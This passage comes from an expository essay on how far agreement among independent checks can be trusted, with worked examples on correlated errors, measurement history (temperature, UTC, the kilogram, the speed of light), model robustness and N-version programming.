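0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107

If the checks were independent, a bad system would pass all three with probability 0.001. Of the 900 bad systems, about 9.7 now pass all three, nine of them through the common cause. As before, 72.9 good systems pass. The odds that a system passing all three checks is good drop from 81:1 to about 7.5:1, and the probability from almost 99% to 88%.

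| Checks passed | Bad systems that pass them all, β = 0 | Bad systems that pass them all, β = 0.1 | Odds that the system is good, β = 0 | Odds that the system is good, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 9:1 | 5.0:1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 81:1 | 7.5:1 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 729:1 | 7.2:1 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 6,561:1 | 6.6:1 |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 387 million:1 | 3.9:1 |

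With a common cause, the share of bad systems that pass every check never falls below βq, which is 1% here, because more checks of the same kind shrink only the second term. The odds even get worse after the third check, because a good system has a 10% chance of failing each further check, while a bad system affected by the common cause passes every time.

Even a small β lowers the odds substantially. If the checks share only 1% of their false passes, the odds after three passes are 41:1, about half of what independence would give. The choice of a fourth check therefore matters a great deal. If a larger β has kept the odds near 7:1 after three passes, a fourth check exposed to the same common cause leaves them there, but an equally accurate one outside it raises them to 68:1. Even a poor check that passes 60% of good systems and 30% of bad ones would double the odds to 15:1 if its errors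 were independent of the others'.

The model is crude, since a real common cause may affect only two of three checks. It also requires an estimate of β, which is hard to make when the common cause is not a visible component. The twelve models of group selection that Wade compared came from different biologists and mostly made different simplifications, but they shared some false assumptions. Wimsatt traces these to a habit of thinking of a group as a collection of individuals rather than as something that itself reproduces and passes on traits.

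Modellers with this habit let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although biologists have known since Darwin that differences in reproduction affect selection more than differences in lifespan. They also assumed random mating, which in these models amounts to blending the groups' traits at each generation. Ronald Fisher had shown in 1930 that such blending makes evolution practically impossible. Finally, they assumed that a single gene controls the trait under selection, but many genes controlled it in Wade's beetles. All three assumptions are familiar simplifications in models of individuals. Wimsatt adds that such habits can reinforce one another, each hiding errors that would have exposed another. The models varied widely in their authors and equations, so a list of these would not have revealed the habit behind their shared errors.

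### When more varied evidence confirms less

This suggests that, other things being equal, evidence from more varied sources supports a hypothesis more strongly. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann presented a model in which the thesis is sometimes false. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) sets out a simplified version of their model.

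In the model, a source is reliable with probability r, in which case its reports are always correct. Otherwise it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Two positive reports can come from two separate sources or from the same source twice. Their combined likelihood ratios are:

two separate sources: [(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)]²

the same source twice: (r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)

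If each reviewer has a 20% chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable reviewer approves patches at random 20% of the time (a = 0.2), approvals of one patch by two reviewers have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.1. If a single reviewer approves it on two separate occasions, the ratio is 7.25. An unreliable reviewer would approve twice only 4% of the time, so the second approval is evidence that the reviewer is reliable, which makes both approvals stronger evidence. With two reviewers, each approval is evidence only about the reviewer who gave it. In this model, using the same source twice gives stronger support whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than a half, which requires that sources are probably unreliable and that unreliable ones seldom give positive reports.

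Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like coin tosses. In 2011 the physicists of the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and they later found biases in their equipment. Repeating the experiment would have reproduced those biases. If an unreliable source has a fixed bias instead of a random one, a second report from it adds nothing. Two approvals from the same reviewer then have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the same as one approval, while approvals from two separate reviewers still have a ratio of 5.1. Under this assumption, separate sources are always better than a single one.

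When sources share only some of their reasons for being unreliable, Claveau finds that a little more independence can weaken the support they provide, but only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. This exception depends on how one measures partial independence. If two sources are completely separate with probability d and otherwise share everything, the likelihood ratio in Claveau's model always rises with d.

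A later model by Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, produces more troubling exceptions. In it, reports can vary by coming from separate sources or by concerning different consequences of the hypothesis. Completely separate sources always give more support than a fully shared one. But testing two different consequences can give less support than testing one consequence twice, even when the sources are probably reliable.

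An invented example shows why. A monitoring tool looks for two traces that an intruder may leave on a computer network. An intruder leaves each trace 20% of the time, and each appears innocently 5% of the time, independently of the other. The tool has a 90% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise it is stuck, and is equally likely to be stuck on alarm or on silence. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of

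(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05) = 2.4

but alarms for both traces have a ratio of only

(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.05) = 1.6

Even an intruder leaves both traces only 4% of the time, so two alarms are more likely to come from a stuck tool. Repeating the first alarm would have left the ratio at 2.4. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. These exceptions don't justify preferring repetition in general. They arise because a result is evidence about the checks as well as about the thing they check. In this example, the paradox would disappear if a second tool looked for the second trace.

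### Too good to be true

A long run of agreement can be evidence of a shared fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, but the test for it is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat the test. One pot in a hundred comes from a manufacturer that added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin.

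The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests in a row. It falls to 90% after ten positives and 62% after twenty, and approaches 50% as the run continues. An ordinary British pot tests positive 70% of the time, so it would produce twenty positives in a row less than once in a thousand attempts, while a contaminated pot would do so about 12% of the time. A run that long therefore suggests contamination, and a contaminated pot's results carry no information about where it came from.

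Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to police line-ups, using error rates based on witness experiments. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Suppose one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

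The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which sat with 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. According to the Talmud, the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and a unanimous verdict seemed to rule out finding any. Under the assumptions of the line-up example, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

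Unanimity is suspicious only if working checks would have disagreed by now. If every check in the running example always passed good systems, a common cause would still limit the odds that a system is good, but more passes would never lower them. Whether the odds keep falling also depends on how the checks behave when the fault is present. Gunn and colleagues note that if the contaminated test still gave slightly different results for British and Italian pots, the probability of a British origin would fall at first but eventually rise again as the weak evidence accumulated.

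An investigator who sees an unbroken run of passes should therefore ask how often it would occur if everything were working. A good system would pass ten checks that each reject 10% of good systems about 35% of the time, so that run is unremarkable. Ten witnesses who each miss a guilty person nearly half the time would all identify that person in about one fair line-up in seven hundred.

### Whether models can be independent

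For measurements, independence is a practical problem, and changing the equipment or the sample can often reduce the influence of a common cause. Some philosophers think the problem is deeper for theoretical models. In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni applied Levins's argument to economics. They separated a model's core assumptions, which describe the causes of interest, from its "tractability assumptions", which modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. Their version required the tractability assumptions to be independent, meaning that the prior probability of deriving the result with one did not depend on the probability of deriving it with another.

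Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot meet this condition. They share a core, so deriving the result from one makes it more likely that the next will give it too. Harris also rejects the argument from coincidence for models. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the person weighed 300 pounds. The person's weight explains the agreement because it causes each reading. But the truth of a prediction does not cause a model to produce it. Several models with different false assumptions could agree by coincidence even if the prediction were true, so its truth does not explain their agreement without a reason to think that the models are adequate for the question.

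Schupbach's account does not require independence, because a new result helps by ruling out a rival explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments such as those on Brownian motion, but doubts that it works for many models. Suppose that two epidemiological models both predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. The hypothesis that the intervention will work in the real world cannot by itself explain why the equations gave that answer. The explanation must also include that both models are adequate, and not merely by luck, for finding out whether it works. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the real system, as models in epidemiology, economics and climate science often do.

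Lehtinen's reply to the 2021 paper, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that the independence condition fails and that agreement among models does not by itself show that their result is true. But it argues that confidence can increase because the condition fails. According to Harris, a second derivation is more likely after the first because both models contain the core. By the same reasoning, obtaining the second derivation should raise confidence that the core is responsible for the result.

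Lehtinen argues that a new derivation can raise confidence in a result even if it only shows that the result does not depend on one suspect assumption. For example, if a model of trade gives the same result with two different formulas for the cost of transport, the result does not need either formula. But it may still depend on the assumption, contained in both formulas, that the cost rises with distance. High confidence requires what Lehtinen calls "absolute independence", which means that every assumption in the family of models must be either true or shown to be unnecessary for the result.

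Other work supports this modest view of what agreement among models can do. *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* (Casini and Landes, 2022) examines two models of financial markets, one based on fluids that change phase and the other on natural selection. Both assume that traders differ in how they behave, and both reproduce real patterns in prices, such as large changes tending to follow one another. Casini and Landes argue that this agreement can confirm that the differences among traders are necessary for the patterns. But they also find that when the models' other assumptions are not independent, repeating a model can confirm more than varying it. The survey *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) points out that a result that holds throughout a family of models can be taken as true of a real city or market only if there is reason to think that the family includes a correct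 model.

Harris seems right that the coincidence argument needs a link between the models and the world, and Lehtinen seems right that ruling out a suspect assumption has some value even without that link. But the group-selection models suggest that even absolute independence, as Lehtinen defines it, may not be enough. Each of the twelve models made at least three of the five false assumptions, so each of the five may have been missing from some model. In that case, a modeller could have shown, one at a time, that each assumption was unnecessary, even though the result always depended on having several of them. Lehtinen could answer that the five assumptions shared a picture of a group as a mere collection of individuals, and that no model had removed it. But the modellers had not recognized this picture as an assumption, and they had no reason to look for it until Wade's results with beetles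 contradicted all their models.

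## How measurement science manages without a final standard

Wade's beetle experiments exposed the error in the group-selection models because biologists could count beetles without using the models. People who measure basic physical quantities often have no such independent result to start from. Nobody could check the first good thermometer against a better one. Yet physicists have since determined some constants to nine or more significant figures, largely by comparing fallible instruments with one another.

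### Temperature before thermometers

To use a thermometer, people convert what it shows (Y), such as the height of a column of liquid, into a temperature (X) using a law, X = f(Y). Testing a proposed law requires knowing both X and Y in a range of cases, but people need the law to find X. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, shows how much the choice of law mattered. Suppose thermometers filled with different liquids are each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, with even divisions between them. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

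In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between the two. On a scale with 80 degrees between the fixed points, mercury read 38.6 instead of 40, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But he assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, using a theory that implied the mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed. A rival theory implied that they were cooler. Both theories wrongly treated heat as a material fluid.

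The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other in the same circumstances. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it, because their readings depended on the glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
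|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault also compared two air thermometers filled to different densities. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, even near 340 °C. The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which holds that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experience can prove it, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure without it.

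Regnault's apparatus contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held little air, so an error there would have had little effect, and the test depended only on whether the final readings agreed.

Agreement between air thermometers did not show that they were right, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out. If air expanded unevenly with temperature, every air thermometer would have the same distortion, and they would agree just as well. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, Regnault tested reliability more than validity. A thermometer filled with another gas also differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C. If such thermometers had also agreed among themselves, comparability would have given no basis for choosing between the two types.

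Above the range of Regnault's tests, people had to compare different types of instrument. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics found his temperatures much too high. Their own methods included timing how long a hot object took to cool, which also relied on an unproven law. Chang, quoted in NYU's slides, concludes that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

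Chang describes the longer history as epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and corrects it. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) retells the early stages. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, and built devices that showed the expansion. They then came to trust these devices over touch, for instance when caves that felt cool in summer turned out to be warmer than in winter. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines. Thomson and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to estimate how far real gases departed from the theory's ideal gas, which allowed physicists to correct the gas thermometers.

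The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard. Tal replies that experiments constrained the choice. Regnault could not have made mercury thermometers comparable by declaring mercury the standard.

### World time without a master clock

By definition, a second is 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in caesium-133 atoms at absolute zero. Nobody can observe an atom at absolute zero, so physicists use a model of each caesium clock to estimate how heat, magnetic fields and other influences change its rate, and correct for them. The most accurate caesium clocks are too complex to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks.

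The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calculates Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) from the readings of about 450 atomic clocks at more than 80 institutions, according to Oscilloquartz's *Where does official time come from* (2026). It takes a weighted average of the clocks, adjusts the average's rate to match the best caesium standards, and then adds leap seconds to keep the scale close to the Earth's rotation. Inside GNSS's *Linking GNSS Data to UTC* calls UTC a "paper time scale" because no physical clock shows it.

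Laboratories therefore find out only afterwards how well they kept time. The BIPM calculated the results for July 2026 on 10 August. In *Key comparison CCTF-K001.UTC* (BIPM 2026), an Austrian laboratory was within 12 nanoseconds of UTC on every listed date, while a Hungarian laboratory's difference from UTC grew from 6,217 to 6,439 nanoseconds. The BIPM also publishes a weekly approximation of UTC for people who cannot wait a month. According to the BIPM's *Annual Review 2025*, this approximation has stayed within a nanosecond of UTC since an upgrade in June 2025.

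A clock gets more weight in the average if it has agreed closely with earlier calculations of UTC. This rule looks circular. Suppose that nine of ten equally weighted clocks share a fault and lose 10 nanoseconds a day, while the tenth keeps perfect time. The average then loses 9 nanoseconds a day. Compared with the average, each faulty clock seems to lose only 1 nanosecond a day and the good one to gain 9, so the rule would take weight away from the only accurate clock.

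Comparing the average with the caesium standards guards against this. An ordinary commercial caesium clock can drift by about 300 nanoseconds in a year, while the best standards would drift by about 3, so the comparison would soon reveal that the average was running slow. The standards could also be wrong, so laboratories compare them with one another to see whether they differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow. This tests the models behind the corrections as well as the clocks.

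### Adjusting the constants together

Many physical constants are connected by equations, so a measurement of one is also evidence about others. The Faraday constant F, for example, is the charge of a mole of electrons, so it equals Avogadro's number N multiplied by the charge of one electron, e. Someone who measures N, e and F has three measurements of only two unknowns.

The international committee CODATA recommends values for the constants by fitting all the accepted measurements at once. The method, called least squares, chooses the values that minimise

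S = sum of [(measured value − fitted value) / stated uncertainty]²

A precise measurement therefore counts for more than a rough one, but none is exempt from correction.

Suppose that each of the three measurements has an uncertainty of one part per million (ppm), and that the measured F is 3 ppm higher than the product of the measured N and e. Let a and b be the corrections to N and e in ppm. The fit has to minimise

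S = a² + b² + (3 − a − b)²

The smallest value is 3, at a = b = 1. The fit adjusts all three measurements equally, raising N and e by 1 ppm each and lowering F by 1 ppm. It also reduces the uncertainty of N from 1 ppm to about 0.8 ppm.

The Birge ratio, named after the American physicist Raymond Birge, compares the remaining disagreement with the stated errors. With n measurements and k unknowns, it is

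R = √[S / (n − k)]

If the errors are independent and the stated uncertainties are right, R should be near 1. Here it is √3, or about 1.7. With only one surplus measurement, chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large about 8% of the time, so this would be a weak warning. A much larger ratio means that some uncertainties are too small or that one of the equations is wrong. Multiplying every uncertainty by R brings the ratio back to 1 without changing the fitted values, but it does not show where the mistake is. A ratio far below 1 is also a warning, because the measurements agree better than they should given their stated uncertainties.

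### How much agreement the kilogram required

Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Measurement institutes wanted to define it instead by fixing the value of the Planck constant h, a basic constant of quantum physics. But first they had to choose that value, because a poor choice would have changed the size of the kilogram.

*Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM* (BIPM 2013), from the international committee on mass, set in advance how much agreement would be enough. At least three independent experiments, including work with two different methods, had to give consistent values of h, each with a relative uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 10⁸, or 50 micrograms in a kilogram. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸.

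One of the methods uses a Kibble balance, in which an electric current I in a coil holds up a mass m against gravity g. The coil then moves through the same magnetic field at speed v, which produces a voltage U. Combining the two steps removes the strength of the field and the length of the wire from the calculation:

m × g × v = U × I

Quantum standards for voltage and resistance connect the right-hand side of the equation to the Planck constant, h. The other method counts the atoms in a polished one-kilogram sphere of silicon-28, using the sphere's volume and an X-ray measurement of the spacing between atoms. Each method has possible errors that don't affect the other, such as a badly aligned coil in the first or a wrong value for the sphere's diameter in the second. This is very close to Campbell's advice to choose measures whose irrelevant components are independent.

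*Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM* (BIPM 2017) records that at least three experiments, covering both methods, had met the condition. That year, Kibble balances in Canada and the United States reached uncertainties of about 1 part in 10⁸. The new definition took effect in May 2019.

Disagreements continued even after the definition gave h an exact value, because every device that produces a kilogram from it has errors. The two institutes with the smallest stated uncertainties obtained discrepant results. Since 2021 countries have therefore used a "consensus value" based on comparisons between institutes. According to BIPM, the third comparison involved six Kibble balances, a related device called a Joule balance and three institutes that used silicon spheres. The two institutes that had disagreed now agree within their expanded uncertainties, which are wider than the standard ones. The resulting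 consensus value, in force since 1 March 2026, is 5 micrograms below the previous one and 12 below the kilogram of the old cylinder.

### The gun, the clock and the speed of light

Specialists in measurement tell a story about a tourist in Zanzibar who asks a retired sea captain how he knows when to fire his noonday gun. The captain says he sets his watch by a clock in the watchmaker's window. The tourist later asks the watchmaker how he sets his clocks, and the watchmaker says he uses the noonday gun.

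The gun and the clock could agree every day while both drifted further from the time everywhere else. If the gun went off when the clock showed 12:08, their owners would have little to guide them. They could trust the gun, split the difference at 12:04, or conclude that the captain no longer fires by the clock.

Something similar happened to physicists measuring the speed of light. The values below are in kilometres per second:

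| Year | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson, rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson, electrical timing of light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel, electrical timing of light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson, electrical timing of light | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen, radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson, radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
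| 1950 | Bergstrand, electrical timing of light | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light in 1942 and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s. Several methods supported this value, two of the studies contained about 3,000 observations each, and later surveys endorsed it. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, so Birge's was too low by about 16.5 km/s, or four times its stated error.

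By Birge's own ratio, the first four results agree suspiciously well. If their stated errors are standard deviations, R is only about 0.2, and independent measurements with those errors would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Birge noticed the same thing in 1957, writing that eight results by four different methods had agreed about twice as well as their errors predicted. It seemed unlikely that the errors of such different methods would all have nearly the same size and direction.

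Birge's explanation was that every precise apparatus at first gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter looks for the causes "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Suppose the true value is 100, everyone believes it is 90, and a new apparatus has three faults that lower its reading by 10, 5 and 5. It first reads 80. The experimenter fixes the largest fault, the reading rises to 90, and the search ends with two faults still in place. A second apparatus with entirely different faults could reach 90 in the same way, and the accepted value would then be a common cause of error in two physically independent methods.

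Birge may have contributed to the problem. He had already favoured 299,776 km/s in 1934, and he obtained the small error for the 1935 result by separating its observations into a "good" cluster and a scattered remainder. The spread of all the observations was about 13 km/s, and an error that large would have made the modern value unsurprising.

People who needed the speed of light for practical work helped to correct it. During the Second World War, engineers who guided British aircraft by radar found that the official speed gave them systematically wrong distances. The American surveyor Carl Aslakson later found that radar distances disagreed with ground surveys. After checking the equipment for faults, he calculated that a speed of 299,792.4 km/s would remove the discrepancy. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently arrived at 299,792.3 km/s. The equivalent in the story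 would be the captain missing a radio programme because his watch was wrong.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1986 that the recommended values of other physical constants, like that of the speed of light, had often changed by more than their stated uncertainties, even as those uncertainties kept shrinking. Random error is fairly easy to estimate by repeating a measurement, but errors that push every repetition in the same direction are much easier to underestimate, because someone has to think of them before estimating them.

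One remedy is blind analysis, in which somebody adds a secret number to the data before the analysis starts. The analysts can still look for faults, but they cannot tell whether a correction moves the result towards the accepted value. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, used blind analysis to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data, and each of six analysis groups also worked with its own secret offset. The groups removed their own offsets only after finishing their analyses, and the clock's offset only after deciding to publish.

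Their 2021 result differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. Analysts who could see that gap would have had a reason to keep looking for faults until it closed. In 2025 theorists adopted a new prediction, which agrees with the measurements. Blinding only hides the expected answer, so it would not have helped if the experiment's magnet had biased all six groups' results.

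### When the measurements conflict

The procedures described so far have mostly ended in agreement. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that evidence from different methods usually conflicts, and that robustness gives no guidance when it does. Historians notice successes such as Perrin's more than the long periods when results disagreed.

Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a claim and another contradicts it, from incongruous evidence, where the results differ so much in kind that comparing them requires doubtful assumptions. In the debate about how influenza spreads, clinicians pointed to patterns of infection that suggested close contact. Some virologists thought the virus travelled through the air, based on animal experiments, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health officials had to choose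 between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. A 2007 British guideline cited the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga argues that nobody had a principled way to weigh a mathematical model against years of clinical experience.

This is partly too pessimistic for quantities with stated uncertainties. Least squares is a rule for combining conflicting results, and the Birge ratio measures how serious the conflict is. But such rules can settle little, as measurements of the gravitational constant G show. In 2018 a team in Wuhan, China, used two methods to measure G and got 6.674184 and 6.674484 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, each with an uncertainty of about 0.000078 × 10⁻¹¹. The two results have a Birge ratio of 2.7.

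CODATA's adjustment that year combined 16 measurements of G, after multiplying their uncertainties by 3.9 to make the results compatible. The recommended value therefore has a larger uncertainty than the one reported for either Wuhan result. This is prudent, but it increases the uncertainty of all 16 measurements when perhaps only a few are wrong. No precise equation connects G to the other constants, so measurements of those constants cannot help to identify which measurements of G are wrong.

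Astronomers face a harder case with the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands. In one approach, they use geometry to measure distances to nearby objects, use those distances to calibrate pulsating stars called Cepheids, and use the Cepheids to calibrate exploding stars in distant galaxies. This gives about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). The other approach fits the standard model of cosmology to faint radiation from the early universe and gives about 67. Forgione (2025), in *The Disunity of Robustness*, notes that both sides appeal to robustness, because each value has support from several techniques.

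Astronomers expected sharper images from the James Webb Space Telescope to help settle the value of the Hubble constant. The telescope confirmed earlier observations of Cepheids, which support the higher value. But a distance ladder based on a type of red giant star had given about 69, and the new telescope's observations of those stars also supported a lower value. Greater precision within each method did not resolve the disagreement between them. Either the ladder contains an undetected error or the standard model of cosmology is incomplete, or both.

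Forgione recommends changing one rung of the ladder at a time while keeping the same exploding stars and data analysis, so that any shift in the result can be traced to that rung. Forgione uses the conflict to locate an error, not to decide which value to believe. This is Wimsatt's fourth step, and a better use of discordant evidence than averaging it. But Stegenga is right that a health official who has to order masks may need an answer before anyone finds the error.

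### What agreement between instruments establishes

Chang, van Fraassen and Tal draw from this history the coherentist conclusion that measurement improves when theories and instruments fit together better, and that nobody can compare them with the world without relying on theories and instruments. Chang writes that "truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, is beyond our reach." In Tal's analysis of UTC, the stability of world time is real empirical knowledge, but it is knowledge about how clocks behave, and one cannot separate the part due to people from the part due to nature.

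Isaac accepts the history but rejects the conclusion. Scientists can always make a classification more coherent by redrawing its categories, as they did when deciding whether Pluto is a planet. A numerical scale leaves them less freedom, because the distance between 98 and 101 is fixed before anyone measures a boiling point. Early experimenters found that the boiling point varied with the shape and material of the vessel. They could choose which vessels to use, but not whether a given vessel would produce repeatable readings. Likewise, the BIPM can give more weight to clocks that agree, but the weighting does not cause the agreement.

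Isaac concludes that precise measurements which converge despite different theoretical assumptions reveal "fixed points" in the world, even if scientists later change their account of what those points are. His conclusion is more modest than the claim that Perrin's results prove that molecules exist, because it concerns only the value of Avogadro's number. Early measurements gave two or three significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had reached nine. This gain in precision seems impossible unless there was something stable to measure.

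The history of measuring the speed of light supports part of this argument, because there was a fixed value and better measurements eventually found it. But the results available in 1942, though precise for their time and obtained by different methods, agreed on the wrong number. Convergence can therefore be good evidence that something stable exists but poor evidence of its exact value. Isaac's argument also applies only to scales with meaningful distances. It gives no similar support to pass-or-fail verdicts on patches, because reviewers can make their verdicts agree by changing what counts as a pass.

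Basso (2022), in *Measuring the social world*, interprets agreement in a way that also covers classifications. Basso argues that scientists who compare instruments are usually assessing them rather than making the argument from coincidence. They work out how each procedure departs from the ideal definition of what it measures, predict how the departure will affect its results, and correct for it. If the corrected results agree better, they have evidence that they understand the procedures.

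In migraine research, questionnaires can underestimate how long headaches last, because people take medication or sleep through them, while a doctor in an interview can ask about this. Researchers should therefore expect questionnaires to give shorter durations than interviews. The same reasoning applies to a patch that makes a program faster by reading from the disk less often. A timer should show a large improvement, while a count of the instructions the processor executes may hardly change. That disagreement would be evidence that both checks work as expected, whereas equal improvements on both would be a reason to investigate.

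This argument avoids some objections to the argument from coincidence, because it does not treat raw agreement as proof of a result. But Birge blamed the error in the measured speed of light on the same practice of correcting instruments until they agree. Whether a correction is legitimate therefore has to depend on where it comes from. A physicist who calculates the effect of heat on a caesium clock before comparing it with other clocks has made a prediction that the comparison can refute. Economists who study income inequality often have no such independent calculation. Surveys miss many of the richest people, so economists estimate the missing income from the gap between survey results and tax records. Because they calculate the correction from this gap, closing the gap is not evidence that the correction is right. They would need to test it on tax records they had not used to calculate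 it.

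## How to find out whether checks share errors

A set of checks can look varied and still share errors, as the twelve models of group selection did. The direct way to find out is to run the checks on items with verdicts we already trust and count how often they are wrong on the same items. Without trusted verdicts, statisticians can try to estimate each check's error rate from the pattern of agreement, but they must first assume something about shared errors.

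### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions side by side and act on the majority's output. This is called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 used two such programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

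In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new tests and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

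Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests more than one program failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected from the individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so the faults were not a product of one classroom. In one case, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers calculated the angle at one of the points but forgot one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, that indicate a line. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

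The gold program was itself another version, so the comparison would have missed any mistake it shared with all 27 students' programs. Knight and Leveson point out that such a mistake would only have strengthened their case against independence, but missing it would have made the programs look more reliable than they were. They also caution that the result came from one small problem and might not extend to others.

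### Why people who never talk make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how separately written programs could fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions then both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

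P(two versions both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs will fail together more often than independent failures would, even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

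Knight and Leveson's counts show how large the second term can be. Their average program failed on 0.07% of tests. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.5 tests per million (0.07% squared), but the average pair failed together on about 13 per million. Nearly all of the joint failures therefore come from the variance, because failures were concentrated on a few inputs that many programs got wrong.

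The formula also applies to the earlier example, in which 90 of 900 bad systems had a subtle defect and passed each check 55% of the time, while the others passed 5% of the time. The mean false-pass rate is 10%, and its square is 1%. The variance adds 2.25%, so two checks together pass 3.25% of the bad systems.

A follow-up to this work, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considers versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so a covariance replaces the variance:

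P(A and B both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance

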